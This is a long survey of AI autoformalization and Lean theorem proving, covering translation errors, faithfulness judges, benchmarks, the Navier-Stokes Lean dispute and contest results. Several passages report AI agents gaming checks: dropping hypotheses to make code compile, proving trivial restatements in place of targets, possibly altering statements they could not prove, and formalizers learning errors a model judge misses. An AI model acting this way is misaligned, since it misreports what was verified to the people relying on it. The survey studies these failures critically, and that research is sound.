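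Some hypotheses are missing from the informal text. *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (Jiang, Li and Jamnik, 2023) gives the example that two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 add up to 3. A reader assumes that the roots are different. The formal statement has to include this hypothesis, because otherwise both roots could be 1 and add up to 2.

The translator also has to find the library definition that fits. "Divisible by 7" could be written with ∣ or as "the remainder is 0". The two are equivalent, but a prover benefits from the form that the library's theorems use. Library definitions can also differ from textbook ones. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A mathematician assumes that the matrices have inverses. But Mathlib defines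 the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample to the literal translation.

A theorem has to be a claim. Part (b) already is one, but part (a) is a question. In *Sage*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to convert a question into a claim, shown here for part (a).

| What the translator writes | Result for part (a) | Drawback |
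|---|---|---|
| The answer | 7 divides 2ⁿ − 1 exactly when 3 divides n | Someone must solve the problem first |
| A placeholder | The set of solutions equals `answer`, which is defined as `sorry` | The prover has to edit the file it was given |
| An existence claim | Some set S contains exactly the solutions | It is true whatever the solutions are |

When a problem that asks for all solutions is formalized as a claim that a solution set S exists, a prover can prove the claim by taking S to be "the set of solutions", without finding any of them. It is therefore safest to include the answer in the statement when it is known. Language models often add an answer even when none is supplied, which makes the theorem false if the guess is wrong and gives away part of the problem if it is right. When Hirtz and colleagues asked for translations without supplying solutions, single-stage methods put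 an answer into 70.9% of the statements. Their own system, Sage, restates the question as a goal before writing Lean, which reduced the rate to 2.7%.

### Examples, retrieval and back-translation

In 2022, the usual method was to show a general language model a few example translations. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, ten problems with their Isabelle translations, then a new problem with its answer attached for Codex to translate. They checked 150 of the resulting statements by hand and found 38 (25.3%) perfect. The most common fault, in 46 cases, was failing to match an informal concept with its definition in Isabelle's library. For a problem about a linear function, for example, Codex made up a property called "linear". It translated the problem correctly once the prompt included an example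 that explained what a line is.

Wu and colleagues then had Codex translate 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the translations were valid Isabelle. After two rounds of expert iteration on these statements, the prover Thor solved 35.2% of the miniF2F test problems, up from 29.9%. If the hand-checked sample was typical, most of the statements were mistranslations, but training on proofs of them still helped. Training on proofs of machine-translated statements later helped AlphaProof too.

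These results are now out of date, but models that rely on memory still make up names. Retrieval addresses this problem. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model reads the informal statement and decides which concepts to look up. A search engine for Mathlib returns two results per query, and the model uses these results when writing the Lean statement.

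Zhang and colleagues measured how much search helps by having an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks with various combinations of tools. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. When the agent could not see Lean's error messages, search raised the share of accepted translations by 13.9 percentage points. When it could see them, search added only about three points, which may be due to chance. Search also doesn't ensure that the model notices a library's conventions, since the agent that produced the faulty statement about matrices had search.

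Another approach is to train a model on pairs of informal and formal statements, but few such pairs exist. Jiang, Li and Jamnik created more by back-translation. They had GPT-4 translate about 332,000 formal statements from Mathlib and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs into English, then trained a smaller model to translate the English back into formal statements.

Turning formal mathematics into prose is easier than the reverse, because a formal statement already contains every hypothesis, whereas a translator working from prose has to supply the missing ones. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier test on 371 university-level problems in which one model translated 62.3% correctly into prose and 13.4% correctly into formal statements.

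After training, two experts found that 16–18% of the smaller model's translations needed little or no correction, compared with none before. They judged the translations without knowing which model had produced each one. The training pairs contained errors. For example, GPT-4 described one Isabelle type as "extended integers", which usually means the integers with both plus and minus infinity, but the type adds only plus infinity. Researchers still use back-translation, with more checking. In *AIPROVER* (2026), Jana, Hoang and colleagues had a coding agent write prose versions of tens of thousands of Lean and Mizar theorems and revise each until a separate model accepted it.

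### What the type checker lets through

Lean can check automatically whether a statement is well formed, so a pipeline can discard translations that don't compile, or return the error message to the model for another try. *FMC* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used error messages this way to produce 9,787 Lean statements from 3,922 olympiad-level problems, without training a model. The paper reports that 64.46% of the statements were of above-average quality or better.

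Error messages help a model write valid Lean more than they help it write the right statement. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 without tools produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With Lean's feedback, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model can often remove an error by dropping the hypothesis that caused it. The acceptance rate was also lower after long repair sessions, at 11.5% for translations that took 19 to 24 steps compared with 82.9% for those that took one or two.

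Pu and colleagues therefore added a language model that compares each compiling statement with the original. If it finds a discrepancy, the translator gets the objection and tries again, for up to three rounds. The pipeline produced about 367,000 pairs, and 31% of them needed a second or third round. Errors that the comparing model misses remain in the data.

### Formalizers trained by reinforcement learning

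Pu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter formalizer on these pairs, then continued with reinforcement learning on 3,000 statements that the pipeline had failed to translate. The formalizer wrote several translations of each statement. A translation received a reward of 1 if it compiled and a language model judged it consistent with the original, and 0 otherwise. As with GRPO, a statement's group of translations was useful only if it included both successes and failures, so the training program dropped the other groups.

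The table compares this formalizer with earlier ones. It gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight translations compiled and satisfied a language-model judge.

| Formalizer | Competition problems (FormalMATH-Lite) | Combinatorics (CombiBench) | Advanced algebra (FATE-X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer, 7B | 76.2 | 16 | 5 |
| StepFun-Formalizer, 32B | 85.9 | 32 | 7 |
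| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, 32B | 94.6 | 49 | 13 |
| ReForm, 32B | 95.5 | 55 | 25 |
| MathForm, 8B, before reinforcement learning | 91.1 | 43 | 25 |
| MathForm, 8B | 95.1 | 47 | 37 |

Reinforcement learning helped most on advanced algebra, where even the best formalizer failed on 63% of the problems. A user who gets eight translations has to work out which is right. Because the reward depends on a language model's assessment, training can teach a formalizer to make mistakes that the assessment misses.

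Jana and colleagues avoid that risk for problems that already have a trusted Lean version. Their program tries to prove in Lean that the new statement and the trusted one imply each other. They train a model to write statements and proofs together, and they reward partial success. A complete proof of an unrelated theorem earns 0.30, an unfinished proof of the right theorem earns 0.50, and a complete proof of the right theorem earns at least 0.90.

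General-purpose models have overtaken several specialized formalizers. On the 227 textbook statements, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83.3% of their formalizations accepted, with one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for these two models. Three older formalizers, including Kimina's and StepFun's, scored between 10.1% and 13.8% with both judges.

The true figure for the two newer models may be higher than 83.3%. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 compiling translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and the review found only four real translation errors. Most of the others were correct statements that GPT-5.2 had misjudged. However, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks during training.

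Hirtz and colleagues report that Sage, which runs on a general model with 27 billion parameters, formalized 87.4% of 175 olympiad problems that nobody had formalized before. A problem counted as formalized if at least one of four attempts compiled and another language model, Gemma 4, approved it in all four checks. Goedel-Formalizer-V2 scored 19.4% on the same problems, but 94.6% on competition problems in the test by Pu and colleagues. The two tests used different problems, judges and numbers of attempts, so accuracy figures from different papers are not comparable.

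### When the definitions don't exist yet

Contest problems mostly use concepts that Mathlib already has, but research papers often use concepts it lacks, which someone must define before stating the theorem. The Hodge conjecture is an extreme case. It is roughly the claim that certain topological features of a smooth shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomials. Stating this requires the cycle class map, which assigns a topological feature to each smaller shape, and Mathlib doesn't include it. According to Xena, a Lean statement proposed in November 2026 relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions.

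A wrong definition is harder to catch than a false theorem. A prover will fail to prove a false theorem, but Lean accepts a wrong definition if its types fit, and every later theorem that uses it will be about the wrong object. *Autoformalization in the Wild* (2025), an early test on real-world definitions, measured whether Isabelle accepted each translation and how many lines were correct before the first error. Neither measure shows whether a definition has the intended meaning.

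Theo, the system that Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, built for research papers, works on the definitions first:

1. An agent extracts the main theorem and lists the concepts that Mathlib lacks, in the order in which they depend on each other.
2. For each concept, another agent lists well-known properties that a correct definition should have. A new notion of distance, for example, should give the same distance from A to B as from B to A.
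3. Several agents separately write the definition in Lean and try to prove these properties.
4. The system picks a version by the share of properties proved, by other agents' judgement of its meaning, and by its length. If no version is good enough, it starts more agents.
5. Once all the definitions are in place, an agent states the main theorem.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized the main theorems of seven papers this way, and human experts checked the results. A definition can still be wrong even if it satisfies all the chosen properties.

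Few benchmarks test this skill. *AutoformBench* (2026) requires systems to build missing theory, but experts have already written the formal statements. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) proposes a benchmark in which a system starts from a textbook's basic definitions and formalizes increasingly advanced statements about them.

### Four conditions on a full translation

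A full translation covers the proof as well as the statement. Jana and colleagues require it to meet four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Can Lean certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type-correctness | Lean's kernel accepts the definitions, statement and proof | Yes |
| Completeness | The proof contains no `sorry` or similar placeholder | Yes |
| Semantic correctness | The formal theorem says exactly what the informal one says, under the same definitions | No |
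| Proof faithfulness | The formal proof follows the strategy of the informal one and adds no assumptions | No |

The last two compare Lean code with prose, which Lean can't process, so a human or a language model has to judge them. Jana and colleagues did not score proof faithfulness because they know of no reliable way to check it.

For the other three conditions, the researchers tested 39 existing systems and their own, AIProver, on 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Most came from the Mizar library, and the rest from a textbook on mathematical logic. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged whether the translations preserved the meaning, without human reviewers. For the Mizar theorems, each model compared the Lean statement with the Mizar original and with the prose version, and a translation passed only if both models approved it in both comparisons.

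With four attempts per theorem, AIProver alone met the three conditions on 36.7% of the theorems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, met them on 41.9% with Claude Opus 5, and on 79.8% when it could call on AIProver. Results on research-level statements can be much worse. Jana and colleagues cite *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), on which the best agent produced valid Lean for 61.8% of the statements but matched the intended meaning for only 11.2%.

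Without AIProver, Claude Code produced code that compiled for 92.2% of the theorems, but the statement was correct for only 41.9%. It had complete proofs for all of the correctly stated theorems. Stating the theorems correctly seems to have been a bigger obstacle than proving them, although the agent may have changed some statements because it couldn't prove the originals.

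## How can anyone tell whether a formal statement says what was meant?

A well-formed statement can have the wrong meaning in several ways. The first example below is the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, with ℕ standing for Lean's natural numbers. The other three are variations on it that are wrong in other ways.

```
-- False: a, b and c can all be 0
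∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

-- Trivially true: no natural number is less than 0
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a < 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

-- Weaker than intended: only about cubes
∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → a^3 + b^3 ≠ c^3

-- Wrong definition: power a n is a^(n+1), not a^n
def power (a : ℕ) : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => a
  | n + 1 => a * power a n
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → n ≥ 3 → power a n + power b n ≠ power c n
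```

A false statement does the least harm because nobody can prove it. A trivially true one is more dangerous. Someone who types a < 0 instead of 0 < a gets a theorem that applies to no numbers, and Lean accepts a one-line proof of it. The faulty definition would be the hardest error to notice. It leaves out cubes, but the proof still needs almost all the mathematics behind the real theorem, so its difficulty would not reveal the error.

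AI agents have produced empty theorems. In *Lea*, Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026) present a tool of the same name that lets a mathematician direct AI agents. In their case study, one agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target. They also mention a run of another system, LeanMarathon, on mathematics that Mathlib lacked. The resulting file passed every structural check but established nothing.

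### How small risks add up

A formal statement depends on every definition it uses, and on the definitions those use. Suppose there are 100 definitions in all, and each is 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require each definition to be about 99.9% likely to be right. Errors by a single AI system may not be independent, because one misunderstanding can make several definitions wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is then higher than 37%, but when there are errors, there tend to be more of them.

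The classification of finite simple groups, which AI agents formalized in October 2026, shows how much there can be to check. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, including about 5,600 lines of definitions. These cover, among other things, the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

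The proof helps rule out wrong definitions. The theorem is roughly that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof gives less protection against a definition that is too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

### Tests that Lean can run

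A prover can try to refute a new statement before anyone tries to prove it. Setting a = b = c = 0 refutes the first version of Fermat's Last Theorem. MechGeo found 14 faulty geometry translations by refuting them. Patel and colleagues' tool counts a refutation as a successful result, and in one example the refutation exposed a hypothesis missing from the original paper, not an error in the translation.

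Failing to refute a formal statement is only weak evidence that it matches the intended meaning, since the other three versions are all true. The prover can check for contradictory hypotheses by looking for an example that satisfies all of them, or by trying to derive a contradiction from them. The trivially true version fails this test because nothing satisfies a < 0.

Definitions need sanity lemmas, such as the well-known properties that Theo tries to prove about each new definition. With the faulty definition, Lean computes power 2 3 as 16 instead of 8. But testing only that every power of 1 is 1 would not reveal the error, because the faulty definition has that property too.

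None of these tests would catch the version about cubes, because it is true, its hypotheses can hold, and its definitions are correct. The only way to find the fault is to compare that version with the theorem someone meant to state.

### Comparing a statement with its source

The usual standard is the judgment of an expert who reads both the informal and formal versions. Liehr and colleagues tell mathematicians that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. They trained their own group with a game in which a language model produced two Lean versions of a theorem, one taken from Mathlib and one with a subtle error. Players had to identify the correct version and find the error in the other. But expert reading is slow, and nobody can read every statement AI systems now produce.

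If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can test whether it and the new version imply each other. Jana and colleagues' program does this, and BEq is a similar measure. The test needs further rules to be useful, because any two proved theorems imply each other. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that 1 + 1 = 2, since a proof of "P implies Q" need not use P. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore accepts two statements as equivalent only if Lean can check a derivation that obeys explicit restrictions, but such restrictions can also exclude pairs that mean the same thing. New mathematics seldom comes with a trusted formal version. Zhang and colleagues had none for their 227 textbook statements, so they used BEq only to compare accepted translations with each other.

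Back-translation, which researchers also use to create training pairs, needs no trusted version. A model translates the formal statement back into prose, and a person or another model compares that prose with the original. The prose may not match the formal statement, however. A model that recognizes Fermat's Last Theorem may write out the famous version and miss that the formal statement allows a to be 0. *SemantEq* cites 2025 work by Yousefzadeh and Cao that found a large disagreement between a back-translation judge and manual review on miniF2F.

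A language model can also compare the Lean code with the original directly, but such judges sometimes reject faithful translations and accept unfaithful ones. Most of the rejections that Zhang and colleagues had re-examined were mistaken. A project at Meta had the opposite problem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations, and it had relied mainly on AI systems to check faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who then read some of the results. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the theorems the system had proved were the ones already in Mathlib.

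A judge also needs the context of a statement. "Ring" means "commutative ring" in some books and not in others, and a book may state its convention only once, in the first chapter. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a test for this problem with 460 items and 4,982 links between phrases in the informal and formal versions, each labeled for faithfulness. A further 146 items leave out the context. They report that correspondences that depend on context are difficult to recover. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier tests of judges used easier mathematics and left out definitions, so it provides 200 graduate-level statements and definitions.

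*SHADOWBENCH* compared automatic measures with human judgment. Two experts labelled the output of six systems on 178 tasks, and these labels gave a ranking of the systems. The table shows how closely each measure reproduced that ranking, where a score of 1 means the same order.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| Share of statements that compile | 0.99 |
| BLEU (similarity of wording to a reference) | 0.90 |
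| BEq+ (a version of BEq) | 0.76 |
| Language-model judge | 0.72 |

Compiling is still not a good test of faithfulness. The six systems' compile rates ranged from 4.5% to 55.6%, and a system that rarely writes valid Lean can't state many theorems correctly. The compile rate can therefore rank systems this unequal, but it can't separate faithful from unfaithful statements among those that compile. SHADOWBENCH calls the ranking a coarse test.

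### Errors in benchmarks

The problems used to test provers also contain misformalizations. Hirtz and colleagues tested Sage's faithfulness check on two labelled collections. One has 859 pairs of informal and formal statements drawn from miniF2F and ProofNet, of which 289 (34%) are labelled "unfaithful".

If a formal statement misstates the problem, a prover can earn points for proving something else. High scores don't rule this out. AlphaProof proved 96.3% of the miniF2F test problems, so at most 3.7% of the formal statements in its version were false. The rest were true, but we can't tell from the score how many of them differed in meaning from the original problems.

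The second collection, ProofNetVerif, pairs informal statements with 3,752 candidate translations, of which 2,610 are incorrect. A judge that rejected every candidate would be right about 70% of the time, so accuracy on such a set means little without separate error rates for correct and incorrect translations.

### When the code proves a different theorem

The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes correctly formalizes a result other than the main one. Of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them (13%) does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open in commutative algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations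 were finished.

A reader who knows Lean can usually spot this kind of mismatch quickly. It misleads people who see Lean code with a paper and assume that Lean has checked the main result.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether their smooth solutions can break down. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 shows that a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. Checking the proof in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result, Quanta reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that anyone can run the check without trusting the company. Tristan Buckmaster, a rival researcher, held back one of his team's related results because its Lean verification was unfinished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

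One dispute was about whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. The official formulation contains four statements, and settling any one of them resolves the problem. OpenAI proved statements C and D, which allow an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's singularity needs this force because the fluid starts at rest and would otherwise stay at rest. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money. Even a perfect Lean translation of the official wording would not settle whether that wording captured what mathematicians wanted to know.

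Bastounis and colleagues raised a different objection in October. They compared OpenAI's written paper with its Lean code and found that the code does not follow the paper's argument.

Their first example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F that repeats periodically in two directions. The operator N differentiates along a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The extra derivative comes from a small difference in method:

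1. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of the waves falls at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Taking m derivatives multiplies each wave by up to about |k|ᵐ, and undoing N multiplies it by up to a constant times 1 + |k|.
3. The terms to be added therefore fall like 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions the sum is finite whenever the exponent is greater than 2, so this is enough.
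4. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent 4, which requires one more derivative of F.

The paper's version looks correct, but it is stronger than what Lean checked.

In the second example, the Lean proof differs from the paper's in both its bound and its method. To show that two solutions are equal, the paper bounds an integral using only the size of their difference within a certain region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the paper's bound can't be derived from it. The paper also relies on a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof argues indirectly and needs only a simpler property of that operator. Human formalizers make similar choices, as the sphere packing team did.

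GPT-6 Astra identified each discrepancy in under four minutes after Bastounis and colleagues told it they suspected one. Confirming the findings by hand was slow. The researchers present only two examples, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

Their simpler examples show how a wrong proof can end up with a Lean certificate. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a "proof" that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the model used it to write a valid Lean proof. An agent that revises its code until Lean accepts it is not required to preserve the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the agent has to find another.

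Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, whatever the accompanying prose says, but they reject the inference that the paper is therefore correct too. OpenAI describes its code as containing formalizations of the paper's "results", which could mean only the main theorems or every lemma as well.

Distinguishing between verifying a theorem and verifying a text resolves most of the dispute. To verify a theorem, someone has to check that the formal statement and its definitions are faithful, and then any valid proof will do. Verifying a text requires matching every definition, lemma and argument with its formal counterpart. The first is enough for readers who want to know whether OpenAI's theorem is true, but those who want to cite Lemma 8.6, or adapt the paper's method to another equation, need the second or an ordinary referee.

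### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on the second task. They imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial p and defines s as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The book then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r is defined only if such an n exists.

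If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so s does not exist and the passage makes no sense. A translator could still define s with Lean's function `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then s is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

The theorem is that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every such polynomial whether s exists. This holds even if the algorithm can use an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will stop. The proof encodes programs as polynomials, so that for any program there is a polynomial for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. Asking whether s exists then amounts to asking whether the program runs forever on some input. With the oracle, an algorithm can test the inputs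 one at a time, but if the program stops on all of them, the search never ends.

Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" give harder problems, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful autoformalization is harder than any problem at a finite level of the hierarchy these layers form.

The result means that no translator, human or machine, can always produce either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. It does not predict how often a system will fail on ordinary papers, whose authors normally show that the objects they define exist. A translator can decline to answer, or add "suppose s exists" as an explicit hypothesis. The `sInf` example matters more in practice, because a library's default values can hide an undefined object in any text.

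Patel and colleagues built a tool for authors who want their text checked as well as their theorem. It links each marked definition and theorem in a paper to its Lean version. A program can mark an item "verified", but only a mathematician can mark it "audited", which means someone has compared the formal version with the paper. The audit mark disappears if the annotation, the Lean code or any project file it imports changes. A full audit of OpenAI's 166-page paper would cover every lemma, whereas an audit of the theorem alone would cover only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

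## How good are the systems, and did forecasters expect it?

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but comparing two provers is harder. A prover's score depends on how many attempts it had, how much computation each attempt used, and whether the problems were in the language model's training data.

### What a pass@k score leaves out

Most papers report pass@k, or success within k attempts. If a prover has probability p of proving a theorem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

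1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 2%, this gives 48% for 32 attempts and 87% for 100.

The number of attempts allowed per problem can change which prover ranks higher. Suppose prover A has a 2% chance of proving each problem in a benchmark on each attempt, while prover B always proves the same 40% of the problems and never proves the rest. With one attempt per problem, A scores about 2% and B scores 40%. With 32 attempts, A scores about 48% and B still scores 40%.

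Attempts also differ in size. In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared a stepwise prover, whose single search could sample 3,200 tactics, with models that write 32 whole proofs. A single attempt by an agent can include even more work. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) point out that one attempt by Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, and one by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work. The papers on both systems report the result as pass@1. Moalla and colleagues' own agent, h1, is a simple loop that keeps a language model working on a Lean file until the proof passes or the money runs out. Some of its successful single attempts took up to 95 hours.

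They therefore compare systems by the money spent per problem. Counting tokens would not be enough, because a token the model writes can cost a hundred times as much as one it rereads from the provider's cache. Dollar figures are also imperfect, because prices change and many published costs cover only successful attempts.

### From miniF2F to PutnamBench

Scores on miniF2F rose from about 30% with Thor in 2022 to 96% with AlphaProof in 2025. Moalla and colleagues no longer use the benchmark because current models solve essentially all of it.

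PutnamBench, a set of problems from past Putnam competitions, followed the same pattern in about two years. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced it, the provers his team had tested had together solved only one of 640 problems in Lean.

| Date | System | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All provers tested at launch | 1 of 640 |
| Spring 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 1,024 attempts | 47 (7%) |
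| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 |
| October 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.5, one attempt | 670 of 672 |

The two 2025 figures before Aleph come from Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, which collects published scores. Aleph's figures come from its developer, Logical Intelligence, which published them on its page *Aleph prover* (2025) and in later versions of that page. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence reported an average cost of about $74 per solved problem, with a maximum of $1,469.

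After a few more attempts at the last two problems, h1 also solved all 672, at an estimated $17.86 per problem including failed attempts. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, it solved 598 for about $1.08 per problem. PutnamBench now mainly measures how cheaply a system can solve its problems. Harder benchmarks still leave room for improvement. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved 90 of 100 algebra problems in FATE-X, which are at or beyond the level of doctoral exams, and 14 of 23 graduate-level theorems in FormalQualBench.

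Scores on ProofNet, another well-known benchmark, are less informative. Its test set has 186 undergraduate problems, and some of ProofNet's formal statements are wrong. The best result in Wizwand's *theorem proving* is 47.3%, by LongCat-Flash-Prover, which is a model with 32 attempts rather than an agent with a large budget.

FormalMATH is much larger, with 5,560 problems from school olympiads to undergraduate courses. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the best prover, a small version of Kimina-Prover, solved 16.46% with 32 attempts per problem. The provers did well in algebra and badly in calculus, and they solved fewer problems when given a human-written solution in prose. These results are from May 2025, before almost all the progress on PutnamBench, so they are a poor guide to what systems can do now.

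### AutoformBench and missing theory

*AutoformBench*, which researchers at Meta and several universities released on 26 November 2026, tests agents on theorems that need theory Mathlib lacks. The researchers took 341 tasks from 24 advanced texts, most of them MIT course materials, and chose results somewhat beyond Mathlib's coverage. Experts wrote each statement and the definitions it needs in Lean, and other experts reviewed their work.

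An agent receives this file and the textbook's proof in prose. It can run Lean and search Mathlib, but it has no internet access and can spend at most $200 per task. It must fill every gap in the file, and 111 of the tasks have more than one gap. A separate program then copies the agent's work into a clean version of the task, checks that the statement and its definitions are unchanged, and runs a second proof checker on the proof.

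| Model | Solved of 341 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 |

Tasks that were hard for one model were largely hard for the others. All nine models solved 129 tasks, none solved 59, and GPT-6 Astra missed only one task that another model solved. Repeating the runs made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 of a sample of 72 tasks in each of three runs, and 45 different tasks across the three runs combined.

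*AutoformBench* concludes that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model can build the missing theory. In GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions, 94% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas, and 73% of the solutions introduced new definitions. The longer Astra's solution to a task was, the fewer models solved that task (correlation −0.84).

This fits the conclusion but doesn't prove it, since a Lean proof can have many lines either because Mathlib lacks the theory or because the argument itself is long. A more direct test would be to give the agents the missing definitions and lemmas and count how many more tasks they solve.

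The evidence that feedback helps is stronger. On the 230 tasks with a single gap, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 when it had to write its answer in one go without tools, and 163 when it could run Lean and revise. Removing the Mathlib search tool made almost no difference, since the agent could still look through the library's files.

Removing the textbook's proof also made little difference. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the book and 200 without it. The researchers attribute this to how much mathematics the models already know.

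### Have the models seen the answers?

Knowing a proof beforehand does not invalidate a test of formalization, since a person who formalizes a theorem usually knows its proof too. But it is a problem if the score is used to measure how well a system finds proofs. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test problems or their solutions.

PutnamBench withholds formal proofs to limit contamination, but prose solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much of this material was in the models' training data. Contamination probably helps less here than on a test that requires only a numerical answer, because a model that has memorized an informal solution still has to translate it into Lean. But the memorized solution can still give the model the idea for the proof, which is the hardest part to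 find.

One precaution is to keep the problems private. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard for ProofBench, a set of advanced undergraduate and graduate problems, uses 100 unpublished problems. Another is to use a contest held after the model was built, so results on new olympiad and Putnam papers are stronger evidence than results on old ones.

Open problems are safer still, because no complete solution exists for a model to repeat. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that a solution may combine known techniques with only a small change, and that experts can need a long time to judge how new it is. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can also learn it, so a fair comparison has to leave that problem out.

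### The contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four, all but the two combinatorics problems, and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the olympiad's rules. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem in 19 seconds, while AlphaProof took days for each of its own. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days.

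In 2025 the gold-level systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which worked in ordinary language, each solved five problems within the official time limits and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers. Google DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on olympiad questions.

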